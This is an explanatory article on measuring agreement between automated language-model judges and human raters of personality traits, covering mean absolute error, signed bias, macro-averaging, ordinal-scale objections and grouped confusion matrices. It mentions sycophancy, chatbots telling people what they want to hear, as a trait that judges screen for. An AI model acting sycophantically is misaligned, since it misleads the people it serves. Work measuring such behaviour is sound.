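# Mean Absolute Error and Confusion Matrices for Comparing Automated and Human Trait Ratings

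## What is compared when software and people score the same trait?

Mean absolute error (MAE) and the confusion matrix are two common tools for comparing an automated judge's trait scores with human ones. An automated judge is a language model or other program that assigns a trait score to a text, usually by following written instructions. A trait score is a number for how strongly a text, or its author, shows a characteristic such as extraversion or sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). MAE is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score for the same item. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each combination of human and judge scores occurs. Researchers compute both from the same pairs of scores, and what either result means depends on where those pairs came from.

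### One text, four scores

Take an invented example. Someone answers the question "What did you do on Saturday?" like this:

> I went to the market with two friends and got talking to half the stallholders. By four I'd had enough of people, so I went home and read.

Three people score the answer for extraversion on a scale from −2 (low) to +2 (high). Ines gives it 0 because the sociable morning and the solitary evening balance out. Paul gives it 1. Ruth gives it 2 because she considers chatting to strangers highly extraverted. A language model with the same instructions also gives it 2.

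Whether the model's score counts as correct depends on which rater it is compared with. Its score equals Ruth's but is one point above Paul's and two points above Ines's. The reference label is the human score that a researcher picks for the comparison, and the model's error on a text is its score minus that label.

The scale comes from Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*. They had four language models write short answers in character, with one trait at a time set somewhere between low and high. The traits were the Big Five of personality psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Eight annotators then scored about 288 of the answers, with three annotators scoring each answer.

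A trait is normally lasting, and one text is a small sample of it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the traits of language models as qualities that may appear as consistent patterns of behaviour, which no single answer can establish. Small samples also limit ratings of people. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, observers' ratings of extraversion correlated at only 0.41 with participants' own ratings, the closest match among six traits. This was partly because the self-ratings covered typical behaviour across situations, while the observers saw one brief task. Agreement between an automated judge and human readers of a text therefore doesn't establish that they have judged the author's personality correctly.

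### What the judge is for, and what a rubric does

Human scoring is slow, and Molchanova and colleagues collected it for only part of their texts. They built an automated judge to score the rest and to let other researchers evaluate new models and prompts without recruiting more annotators. This works only if the judge's scores can substitute for human ones, so they compared the two.

The rubric, or written scoring instructions, in Molchanova and colleagues' study defined the trait and described a high scorer (maximum 2) and a low scorer (minimum −2). The judge, GPT-4 Omni, first had to list clues in the text, then reason from them in at most 130 words, and only then choose a score. It also had to mark whether the choice rested on explicit signs, implicit signs or intuition. The annotators had the same instructions for detecting the trait. This matters because if people and the program use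 different definitions, a gap between their scores may only reflect that difference.

This rubric describes only the two ends of the scale. Raters must decide for themselves how to distinguish the levels between them, including what separates a 1 from a 2, so Paul and Ruth could both have followed it correctly.

### An order without fixed distances

A scale like this is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but the distances between them need not be equal. The term goes back to Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces the passage where he lists personality traits as an example. Stevens argued that any relabelling that keeps the order leaves an ordinal scale intact, so medians are legitimate on it, but means and standard deviations strictly are not.

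Comparing mean ratings can give different results depending on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose three raters give one text 0, 0 and 2, and give another 1, 1 and 1. The means are 0.67 and 1, so the second text looks more extraverted. If the five levels are relabeled −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5, perhaps because the extreme levels are much further out, their order stays the same, but the means become 1.67 and 1, and the first text looks more extraverted. The medians are 0 and 1 with either set of labels.

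Researchers average such scores anyway. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the levels as evenly spaced. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false effects, hide real ones and reverse which of two groups has the higher mean. They recommend models that estimate the spacing from the data, and warn that the problem cannot be reliably detected from an analysis that assumes even spacing.

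Continuous scores are not obviously better than levels. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts continuous Big Five scores for short videos into five levels, from very low to very high, on the grounds that such levels suit both human judgement and the output of language models. It then reports MAE across those levels, which assumes that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 1 to 2. This assumption is about the scale rather than the judge, and it may be tolerable for a rough measure of error.

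### Zero is an answer, "cannot tell" is another

Ines gave the market text 0 because she saw evidence on both sides and it balanced. If a fourth text read "The bus was late and it rained," a rater might want to put 0 for extraversion for a different reason, that nothing in the text points either way.

Molchanova and colleagues used a score of 0 for a balanced showing of the trait and a separate answer, "Nondistinguishable", for when the rater could not tell. In their rubric, they instructed raters to answer "Nondistinguishable" unless the text held substantial and convincing indicators, and to pick a number only with a high degree of confidence.

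Counting "cannot tell" as 0 fills the middle of the scale with texts that carry no information about the trait, and it lets a judge look accurate by answering 0 whenever it lacks evidence. Leaving those texts out limits the comparison to texts to which both the people and the judge gave a number. If the people score a text 2 and the judge answers "cannot tell", they disagree, but the disagreement has no distance in scale points, so no average distance can include it. The number of such cases has to appear beside the average.

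### From several ratings to one label

The simplest reference label is one person's rating. It takes little work to collect, but it reflects all of that person's quirks. If Ruth were the only annotator, for example, the judge would have a perfect score on the market text. With several annotators, a researcher can use the majority vote, the median (the middle rating when sorted) or the mean, which can give different labels.

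| Ratings | Majority vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | none (tie) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the market text, each score has one vote, so the vote is tied. The mean is 1, the same as if all three raters had scored the text 1. A researcher who relies on votes needs a rule for ties and could ask a fourth person or drop the text. However, dropping tied texts removes the ones that people found hard, which will probably make the judge look more accurate than it is.

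The last two rows have the same mean but very different ratings. In one, two raters saw a balance and the third saw a strong extravert. In the other, the raters split between the two ends of the scale, and the mean falls at a point that none of them chose. A vote or a median keeps the majority's answer and ignores the dissenting rating, while a mean includes that rating but doesn't show how far it was from the others.

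One study can use more than one kind of label. Molchanova and colleagues settled their final human assessments by vote, but used the annotators' average to measure how far the judge's scores were from the human ones. Each choice suits its purpose, since only a category needs a single winner. However, the two results are based on slightly different versions of the human answer.

### The full table of scores

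Once every text has a label and a judge score, a researcher can put the pairs in one table. The table below uses invented data for 100 texts, and each label is the median of three human ratings. Rows are human labels and columns are judge scores.

| Human label | Judge −2 | Judge −1 | Judge 0 | Judge +1 | Judge +2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **−1** | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
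| **0** | 0 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| **+1** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 25 |
| **+2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 8 | 16 | 26 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and people gave the same score to the 52 texts on the diagonal from top left to bottom right (6 + 9 + 14 + 13 + 10), so exact agreement is 52%. Another 39 texts are one cell to the left or right of the diagonal, which brings within-one agreement to 91%. The judge tends to score higher than people do, with 33 texts to the right of the diagonal, where its score is higher, and 15 to the left, where its score is lower.

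Readers can calculate MAE from these 25 cells, since each cell has a fixed distance from the diagonal. They can also use the cells to make a smaller table that merges neighbouring scores into low, middle and high. They cannot recover the 25 counts from an average or a merged table, which is a good reason to publish the full one.

A confusion matrix has no row for a mean label such as 0.67, so a researcher who uses means must round them first or use them only to calculate the mean absolute error. If "cannot tell" is a permitted answer, the matrix needs a sixth row and column.

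### Same score or same order

Two raters agree, in the strict sense, when they give the same score, whereas their scores correlate when they rise and fall together. People often report one as if it were the other, but scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching.

Suppose people give five texts the scores −2, −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the judge gives them −1, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The judge is one point too high every time. Exact agreement is zero, while the correlation is a perfect 1, because the judge puts the texts in the same order with the same gaps. (On a bounded scale such an offset cannot last all the way up. If people give a text +2, the judge has no higher score left, and the error disappears at the top.)

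A judge can also agree with people on most texts without being able to tell one text from another. If people give 90 out of 100 texts a score of 0, a judge that scores every text 0 agrees with them 90% of the time. Its correlation with the human scores is undefined because its own scores never vary.

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had language models converse with a "subject" model that had an assigned personality, then fill in a questionnaire about it. Human annotators rated the subjects from the dialogues. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 for extraversion. Spearman's coefficient compares only rank order, so it could be 0.76 even if the models' ratings averaged half a point above the human ones. Rank correlation was useful elsewhere in their design because the assigned personalities ran from 1 to 6 and the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, so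 subtracting one from the other would have meant little.

Which property matters depends on the use. Finding out which of two chatbots is more sycophantic requires only the right order, which a constant offset doesn't change. But flagging every text that scores +1 or higher requires accurate scores, because a judge that scores one point too high will also flag every text that should get a 0. A constant offset is easy to correct by subtracting it from the scores, but a correlation alone will never reveal it.

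### Why extraversion is easier to see than neuroticism

Some traits are easier to observe than others. Extraversion shows in talking, joining in and taking charge, but neuroticism is largely a matter of worry and low mood, which a person can feel without displaying. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) built a model on this difference, which predicts that people should know their own neuroticism better than others do. Vazire tested it on 165 participants, who rated themselves and were rated by friends and strangers. These ratings were checked against the participants' behaviour in a leaderless group discussion and a stressful speech on camera. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that self-ratings were more accurate for inner traits such as anxiety, while strangers spotted extraversion as well as friends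 or the participants themselves did.

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples to measure the gap. One measure was the expected correlation between two randomly chosen observers' ratings of the same person. They used emotional stability, which is neuroticism scored in reverse.

| What the observers had | Extraversion | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|
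| All kinds of observer | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Strangers, all kinds of material | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Strangers, sound and picture | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Strangers, text or online chat only | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The last row is closest to the situation of anyone who scores a text. Two strangers reading the same person's writing barely agreed on emotional stability, though this result rests on only four samples with 243 people in all. Connelly and Ones explain such differences with a model from the psychologist David Funder, in which the trait has to produce relevant behaviour, the behaviour has to be available to the observer, and the observer has to notice it and interpret it properly. For neuroticism, a few sentences about a Saturday can easily fail at the first or second step, and careful reading can't make up for that. Connelly and Ones also caution that observers may agree because they share a stereotype,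 so even high agreement is imperfect evidence of accuracy.

It is less clear whether the pattern holds for texts that language models write to order. The annotators in Molchanova and colleagues' study agreed least on neuroticism, as the psychology predicts, but only by a small margin. Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several raters with what chance would produce, was 0.57 for placing a text in the right neuroticism score group, 0.58 for extraversion and 0.70 for agreeableness. Huang and Hadfi expected weak agreement on neuroticism between their models' self-ratings and the observing models' ratings, but did not find it. One plausible reason is that a model instructed to act neurotic puts its worries into words, while a worried person might keep quiet.

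## What does mean absolute error measure, and what does it hide?

To calculate mean absolute error, subtract the human label from the judge's score for each text, drop any minus sign, and average the results. For n texts, with j for the judge's score and h for the human label, the formula is:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert j_i - h_i\rvert$$

Here are six invented texts on the scale from −2 to +2.

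| Text | Human label | Judge | Judge minus human | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | +2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| F | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | **0** | **6** | **12** |

The absolute errors add up to 6, so the MAE is 1.0. In the earlier table of 100 texts, the judge was one point off on 39 texts and two points off on 9, so its MAE is (39 + 18) / 100 = 0.57.

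### Points, order and large misses

MAE is in scale points, so anyone who knows the rubric can interpret it. An MAE of 0.57 means the scores were off by a little over half a level on average. MAE also reflects the size of each error, whereas the share of wrong answers counts texts A and E as one mistake each, although the judge was one point off on A and three points off on E.

Squared error also uses the order of the scores, but it gives large misses much more weight. Text E accounts for half of the total absolute error and three quarters of the total squared error. One mistyped label therefore affects MAE less than it affects squared error. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the large misses are. In *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani (2009) report the argument that squared error suits the scoring of product reviews because different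 reviewers may well give identical reviews neighbouring scores, so small misses mean little and large ones deserve the extra weight. The same could be true of trait scores. If the judge gave text E −1 because it failed to detect the sarcasm, that error may matter more than the three one-point misses combined.

### Why the median is the safest answer

Suppose a judge has to score a text that ten readers disagree about. Two would give it −2, one −1, one 0, two +1 and four +2. The judge's score will be compared with the score of one reader picked at random. Which score has the lowest expected absolute error?

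If the judge's score starts at −2 and rises one point at a time, each step takes it one point further from every reader at or below its current score and one point closer to every reader above it. The first step moves it away from two readers and towards eight, so the expected error falls from 2.5 to 1.9. The error then falls to 1.5 at 0 and 1.3 at +1. Six of the ten readers are at or below +1, so the step to +2 moves the judge away from six readers and towards four, and the error rises to 1.5. The expected error is lowest at the first score with at least half of the readers at or below it, which is the median.

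This works for any set of readers. Let F(x) be the probability that the human rating is x or lower. Moving from x to x + 1 changes the expected error by F(x) − (1 − F(x)) = 2F(x) − 1. This is negative as long as F(x) is below one half, and never negative after that. Fractional scores don't help, because the expected error follows a straight line between two whole numbers, so no value in between can beat both ends. (If F(x) is exactly one half, x and x + 1 tie.)

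The best answer depends on the measure. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the best judge gives the majority vote under exact agreement and the mean under root mean squared error. For the ten readers, those answers are +2 and 0.5, while the median, which is best for mean absolute error, is +1. A judge can therefore do badly on one measure because its answers suit a different one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrates this with simulated prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true expected value. Another gave 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant forecaster had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. When the informed forecaster gave the median instead,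 its error fell to 0.86.

For trait judges, the median result has an awkward consequence. If a text holds little evidence about the trait, the plausible ratings for it look much like the ratings for the whole collection, and the best answer is the median of the collection. A judge that is often unsure can keep its MAE low by giving the same safe score again and again. (The safe score need not be in the middle of the scale. If 60% of readers would say +2 and 40% would say −2, the median is +2.)

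Language models seem to avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which their scores clustered towards the centre of the scale. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models predicted people's own answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. On several items, all the models' predictions were too low for high scorers and too high for low scorers. DeepSeek's predictions had the lowest average correlation with the real answers, often near zero or negative, yet they had the lowest MAE on four of the ten items. On those items, a researcher who looked only at MAE would have picked the model that was worst overall at distinguishing between people.

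### Which way the errors go

Signed bias is the average of judge score minus human label, keeping the sign of each difference. For the six texts it is 0, because the three errors of +1 cancel the −3. The MAE is 1.0, the same as for a judge that scored every text one point too high. A report needs both measures, because signed bias can miss errors that cancel and MAE doesn't show the direction of errors.

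MAE and signed bias together also give the amount of error in each direction. MAE is the average overshoot plus the average undershoot, and signed bias is the average overshoot minus the average undershoot. Half their sum is therefore the overshoot, and half their difference is the undershoot. In the table of 100 texts, the MAE is 0.57 and the signed bias is +0.23, so the overshoot is 0.40 and the undershoot is 0.17.

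*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports MAE and signed bias for two small open models. LLaMA-3-8B had an MAE of 27.71 and a bias of +23.04, so about 92% of its error came from scoring too high. Qwen2.5-7B had an MAE of 18.64 and a bias of +9.54, which puts that share at about 76%. Subtracting a constant from LLaMA's scores would probably remove much of its error, and the constant that minimizes MAE is the median error, not the mean. But the correlation with human ratings would stay at 0.28, so the model would still be poor at telling texts apart.

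Signed bias can be just as misleading on its own. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared 120 judge designs, built from ten language models, with average human ratings of sentiment in short sentences. On a scale from 1 to 7, the designs had an average bias of 0.07 points, ignoring direction, but a mean absolute error of 0.37. Two older programs that score sentiment from word lists and rules made larger errors on individual sentences but had less bias, 0.05 and 0.02, because their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out more fully.

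MAE also penalizes overrating and underrating equally. This is often wrong in medicine, where calling a severe case healthy can do far more harm than the reverse. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, 2026) replaces distance with a table of penalties. In one of its examples, the penalty is 8 for grading a patient one level too low and 4 for one level too high. A team that uses a judge to screen for sycophancy may also want to penalize underrating more, if a missed case is worse than an unnecessary check.

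### Comparing scales of different lengths

An MAE of 0.5 is 1/8 of the range on a scale from −2 to +2, but only 1/200 of the range on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare MAEs across scales, researchers usually divide each one by its scale's range, which is the highest possible score minus the lowest. For a five-point scale, the range is 4, not 5.

Rescaling the scores before the comparison has the same effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for scores on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100) and converted them all to the 1 to 7 scale, so 50 out of 100 became 4.

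This puts the numbers on a common scale, but it can't make judges use the original scales in the same way. The scales from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7 both have seven levels, so scores convert exactly between them. Yet judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than halfway up the scale, and the effect shrank when longer prompts explained what each score meant. A zero in the middle makes sense for extraversion, which has a natural opposite. For sycophancy, it's less clear what −2 would mean, so a scale that starts at "none" is probably safer.

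### When one score dominates

Suppose people score 80% of a collection +2, 15% of it +1 and 5% of it −2. A judge that answers +2 without reading anything is right on the first group, one point off on the second and four points off on the third:

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.35

This MAE of 0.35 is lower than the 0.57 of the judge in the table of 100 texts, which did respond to what it read, but the comparison is unfair because the two collections differ. An MAE should be compared with that of the best constant judge on the same texts, which, by the median result, always gives the median label. For the 100 texts, that label is 0, and always answering 0 gives an MAE of 0.95. The real judge's MAE is 40% lower. On the skewed collection, a judge would need an MAE below 0.35 to show that reading the texts helped it at all.

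Baccianella and colleagues found that their trained system could do worse than a constant answer. They used hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, of which 45% had five stars, 34.5% had four and only 3.9% had one. The best constant answer for these reviews is the median, four stars, rather than the most common score, five. Always answering four gives an MAE of about 0.81, and always answering five gives about 0.91. When the system predicted the separate ratings that guests gave for value, its MAE was 0.847, compared with 0.756 for a constant answer.

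Their remedy is macro-averaged MAE. It takes the average error separately for each human score, then averages those averages, so every score counts equally however rare it is:

$$\text{MAE}^{M} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,h_i = c}\lvert j_i - h_i\rvert$$

C is the set of human scores that occur, and n_c is the number of texts with human score c. The original formula averages over every level of the scale, so it is undefined when a level has no texts. The version here skips empty levels and comes from *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification* (Sakai, 2021). On the skewed collection, the judge that always gives +2 has average errors of 0, 1 and 4 for the three scores that occur, so its macro-averaged MAE is 5/3, or about 1.67. The hotel system does beat the best constant answer on this measure, but only narrowly, with 1.085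 against 1.200.

Ordinary and macro-averaged MAE can rank the same systems very differently. Sakai notes that in a 2016 competition to score the sentiment of tweets on five levels, a baseline that always answered "neutral" ranked first of 12 entries on ordinary MAE and tenth on macro-averaged MAE. The correlation between the two rankings across all 12 entries was −0.03.

With macro-averaging, a few texts can decide the result. If the skewed collection has 100 texts, only five have the label −2, but they account for a third of the score. One more point of error on one of them adds 0.067 to the macro-averaged MAE, while one more point on a +2 text adds 0.004. Macro-averaging also requires mean labels to be rounded to whole levels, as a confusion matrix does. Ordinary MAE is still the right measure of how far off the judge will be on a typical text from a collection with the same skew.

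The separate averages are often more informative than either summary. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with answers drawn from the general population's scores, and with the models' answers without the posts. Having the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better on people near the middle of a trait. For people at either end, the predicted scores often stayed close to the centre, or were accurate at one end and poor at the other. A single average over everyone would have hidden this, since most people are near the middle.

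Baselines that use no information about the individual are hard to beat under other measures too. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), across 1,567 people, the average answer of the other participants correlated more strongly with a person's own answers (0.415) than a language model's predictions did (0.350).

### Labels that no whole number can match

If three people rate a text 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1.33. A judge that can only give whole numbers does best with 1, which is still 0.33 off. With three raters, the mean is either a whole number or a third of a point away from one, so the lowest possible MAE for the collection is a third of the share of texts with a fractional mean. If 60% of the texts have a fractional mean, even a perfect judge can't get below 0.20. This affects Molchanova and colleagues' comparison, since they measured the judge's distance from the average of three annotators.

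Rounding probably also explains part of a result from Vaugrante and Hagendorff. Judges on their two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had a lower MAE than judges on the two seven-level scales (0.44 against 0.55), which the researchers interpret as a slight gain in performance. But the human labels were averages of 10 or 15 ratings, so most of them probably fell between whole numbers, where only judges on the finer scales could match them.

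The median of three ratings is always a whole number, so using it as the label removes the problem. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by language models, also uses medians to combine the verdicts of three automated judges.

Alternatively, the judge can give fractional scores. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might write next, and normally only the most likely one is used. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. They tested it on picking the better of two answers, so their results don't show how much it would reduce MAE on trait scores. The gain may also be small for a judge like Molchanova and colleagues', which reasons before it scores. Wang and colleagues found that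 reasoning first concentrates the probability on fewer scores, which leaves the average close to the most likely score.

Fractional scores only make sense if the label is a mean. If three raters give 1, 1 and 2, a judge's score of 1.33 differs from the individual ratings by 0.44 on average, while a score of 1 differs by only 0.33. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to ask a forecaster for a mean and then score it by absolute error, and the same mismatch can arise here.

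### Can ordinal scores be subtracted at all?

Every calculation so far has treated the step from 0 to +1 as equal to the step from +1 to +2. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) object that an ordinal scale does not justify this assumption. Following Stevens, they argue that a measure for such scales should give the same result after any relabelling that keeps the levels in order. Neither MAE nor its macro-averaged version meets this requirement.

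The failure can change which judge ranks higher. Suppose that, on ten texts, one judge confuses 0 with +1 twice, and another confuses +1 with +2 once. Their MAEs are 0.2 and 0.1, so the second judge is better. If we relabel the five levels −5, −1, 0, 1 and 5, as in the earlier example about means, the first judge's MAE stays at 0.2, but the second's rises to 0.4.

Amigó and colleagues propose a measure that takes the distances between levels from the data instead. The more items lie between two levels, the farther apart they are. In their example, a seven-level scale for reviewing papers, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are nearly opposite verdicts if reviewers hardly ever go beyond them, but close together if most reviewers take a clear stance. The measure also gives more credit for getting a rare level right. On the skewed collection, the judge that always gives +2 would score 0.65 out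 of 1, although it matches the human label 80% of the time.

The drawback is that the penalty for a mistake now depends on the collection. Confusing 0 with +1 could be a serious error in one set of texts and a trivial one in another, which makes results hard to compare between studies. The evidence that the measure works better is also mixed. Amigó and colleagues found that it reflected three other measures at once better than its rivals did, coming first or a close second on six real datasets. Sakai points out that this result depends on which three measures they chose. Sakai also repeatedly split the competition data in half and checked how closely each measure's rankings of the entries agreed between the halves. On the 2016 data, the average correlation was 0.81 for the new measure and 0.93 for ordinary MAE. On the 2017 data, it was 0.87 for both.

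Sakai does not consider equal steps "a practical problem", because researchers can change the weights. If confusing +1 with +2 is worse than confusing 0 with +1, they can give it a larger weight, as Dvora and colleagues do for medical grades. This doesn't answer the theoretical objection, since someone still has to choose the weights and an ordinal scale doesn't determine them. But it does make the choice explicit, so others can dispute it.

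For most validations of trait judges, the practical reply seems good enough if the researchers check whether their conclusion depends on the spacing. In the table of 100 texts, if the outer steps (from −1 to −2 and from +1 to +2) are twice as long as the inner ones, the judge's MAE rises from 0.57 to 0.78, and the MAE of a judge that always gives 0 rises from 0.95 to 1.20. The real judge's MAE is then 35% lower than the constant judge's, rather than 40% lower. The best constant answer is still 0, because the spacing doesn't change the median rating.

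## What does a grouped confusion matrix show, and what does grouping lose?

A grouped confusion matrix merges neighbouring scores in the full table into a few levels, such as low, middle and high. It shows which levels the judge confuses, which MAE can't show because it averages all the errors together. Grouping hides the differences between scores merged into the same level.

### From five scores to four levels

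Grouping the scores in the earlier table of 100 texts into low (−2 and −1), middle (0) and high (+1 and +2) reduces its 25 cells to nine. Each new count is the sum of a block of old ones. For example, the people and the judge both scored 20 texts low, which is the sum of the four cells at the top left of the full table (6 + 3 + 2 + 9). Molchanova and colleagues grouped their personality scores this way.

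The people and the judge both gave a number for all 100 texts. If the collection held 20 more texts for which the people, the judge or both answered "cannot tell", that answer would get its own row and column in the matrix.

| Human level | Judge low | Judge middle | Judge high | Judge "cannot tell" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20 (63%) | 7 (22%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (6%) | 32 |
| **Middle** | 3 (9%) | 14 (40%) | 13 (37%) | 5 (14%) | 35 |
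| **High** | 1 (2%) | 5 (12%) | 34 (83%) | 1 (2%) | 41 |
| **Cannot tell** | 1 (8%) | 6 (50%) | 1 (8%) | 4 (33%) | 12 |
| **Total** | 25 | 32 | 51 | 12 | 120 |

The percentages are row shares. They give the judge's answers for texts that people put at one level, so the second row means that the judge agreed with people on 40% of the middle texts and called 37% of them high. (Some researchers put the judge in the rows and people in the columns, so it is worth checking which way round a published table is.)

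### Precision, recall and F1

Recall for a level is the share of the texts people put there that the judge also put there, or the diagonal count divided by the row total. Precision is the share of the texts the judge put at a level that people also put there, or the diagonal count divided by the column total. For high, recall is 34/41 and precision is 34/51.

A judge can get perfect recall for high by calling everything high, at the cost of precision. F1 combines the two:

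$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{row total} + \text{column total}}$$

F1 is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.55.

| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
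| Low | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 32 |
| Middle | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 35 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 41 |
| Cannot tell | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 |

To get one number for the whole table, researchers often weight each F1 by the number of texts that people put at that level. Here the weighted average is 0.59. (Weighting recall in the same way adds nothing, because it always equals the share of exact matches, which is 72/120, or 60%.)

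The weighted average has the same weakness as ordinary MAE on a skewed collection, since a rare level barely affects it. If the F1 for "cannot tell" fell to 0 and the others stayed the same, the weighted average would fall by only 0.03, while the unweighted average of the four levels would fall from 0.55 to 0.46. F1 also doesn't use the order of the levels. If people call a text high, the F1 for high is the same whether the judge calls it middle or low.

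### Which level goes wrong, and in which direction

The judge scored the original 100 texts too high on average. The grouped table shows that this happened mostly with the middle texts, which the judge rated high 13 times and low only three times. A team that wants to fix this judge should probably start with its instructions for telling a balanced text from a mildly extraverted one.

The bottom row contains the 12 texts that people could not place. The judge put half of them in the middle, apparently treating a lack of evidence as balanced evidence. The MAE excludes all 20 texts with a "cannot tell" rating.

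Two judges can also have the same MAE but make opposite kinds of mistake. Suppose people score 90 texts, 30 each at −1, 0 and +1, and both judges use only those three scores.

| Human level | Judge A: low / middle / high | Judge B: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 30 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 10 / 0 |
| **Middle** | 10 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| **High** | 0 / 0 / 30 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| **Total** | 40 / 10 / 40 | 20 / 50 / 20 |

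Each judge is one point off on 20 texts, so both have an MAE of 0.22, a signed bias of 0 and 78% exact agreement. But A puts too few texts in the middle, and B puts too many there. If the task is to find the high texts, A finds all 30 but raises 10 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises none.

A real automated judge can be just as lopsided. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law as correct or incorrect, then compared its marks with human ones. The marks agreed on 88.3% of the answers. Almost all the disagreement went one way. GPT-4o rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. The researchers then read some of the mismatched answers, which they could not have picked out from the agreement rate alone, and found that GPT-4o treated the official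 answer as an absolute standard and tended to penalize answers that gave more detail.

### Why researchers group scores

In the market example, grouping breaks the tie between the three raters, because Paul's 1 and Ruth's 2 both become high. Grouping can never lower the share of exact matches between raters, because identical scores always fall in the same level, but kappa, which corrects for chance, can fall. There is also a good case for ignoring the gap between Paul and Ruth, because the rubric didn't define the difference between a 1 and a 2.

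Small counts are another reason to group scores. With 100 texts in 25 cells, seven cells of the full table were empty and another eight held three texts or fewer. Only 10 texts had a human score of −2, so one text changes the judge's recall for that score by 10 percentage points. After grouping, 30 texts have a low human score, so one text changes recall for that group by about three points.

Decisions often depend on levels too. In *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation*, Polat, Ergenc and colleagues (2022) trained image models to grade a bowel disease from 0 to 3. European and American guidelines for drug development treat 0 and 1 as remission, and 2 and 3 as moderate to severe disease. When the researchers merged the grades this way, the models' accuracy rose from 76–79% to 94–96% without retraining.

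Some of that rise came from grouping making a constant guess more accurate. In the full collection of images, always answering 0 would be right 54% of the time, and always answering "remission" 81%. But the models also cut the constant guess's error rate by a larger proportion after grouping. The best model graded 21.2% of the images wrongly and had an MAE of 0.215, so nearly all its errors were off by one grade. Most of these didn't cross the line between grades 1 and 2, so a doctor who only needs to know whether a patient is in remission can ignore them.

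### Neighbours on opposite sides of a cut

Grouping makes texts with similar ratings look different if they fall on opposite sides of a cut point between levels. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, illustrates this with four people, A, B, C and D, in order along a scale. B and C are close together on either side of the median, while A and D are at the far ends. Splitting the scale at the median makes A and B identical, even though they are further apart than B and C, and makes B and C differ as much as A and D.

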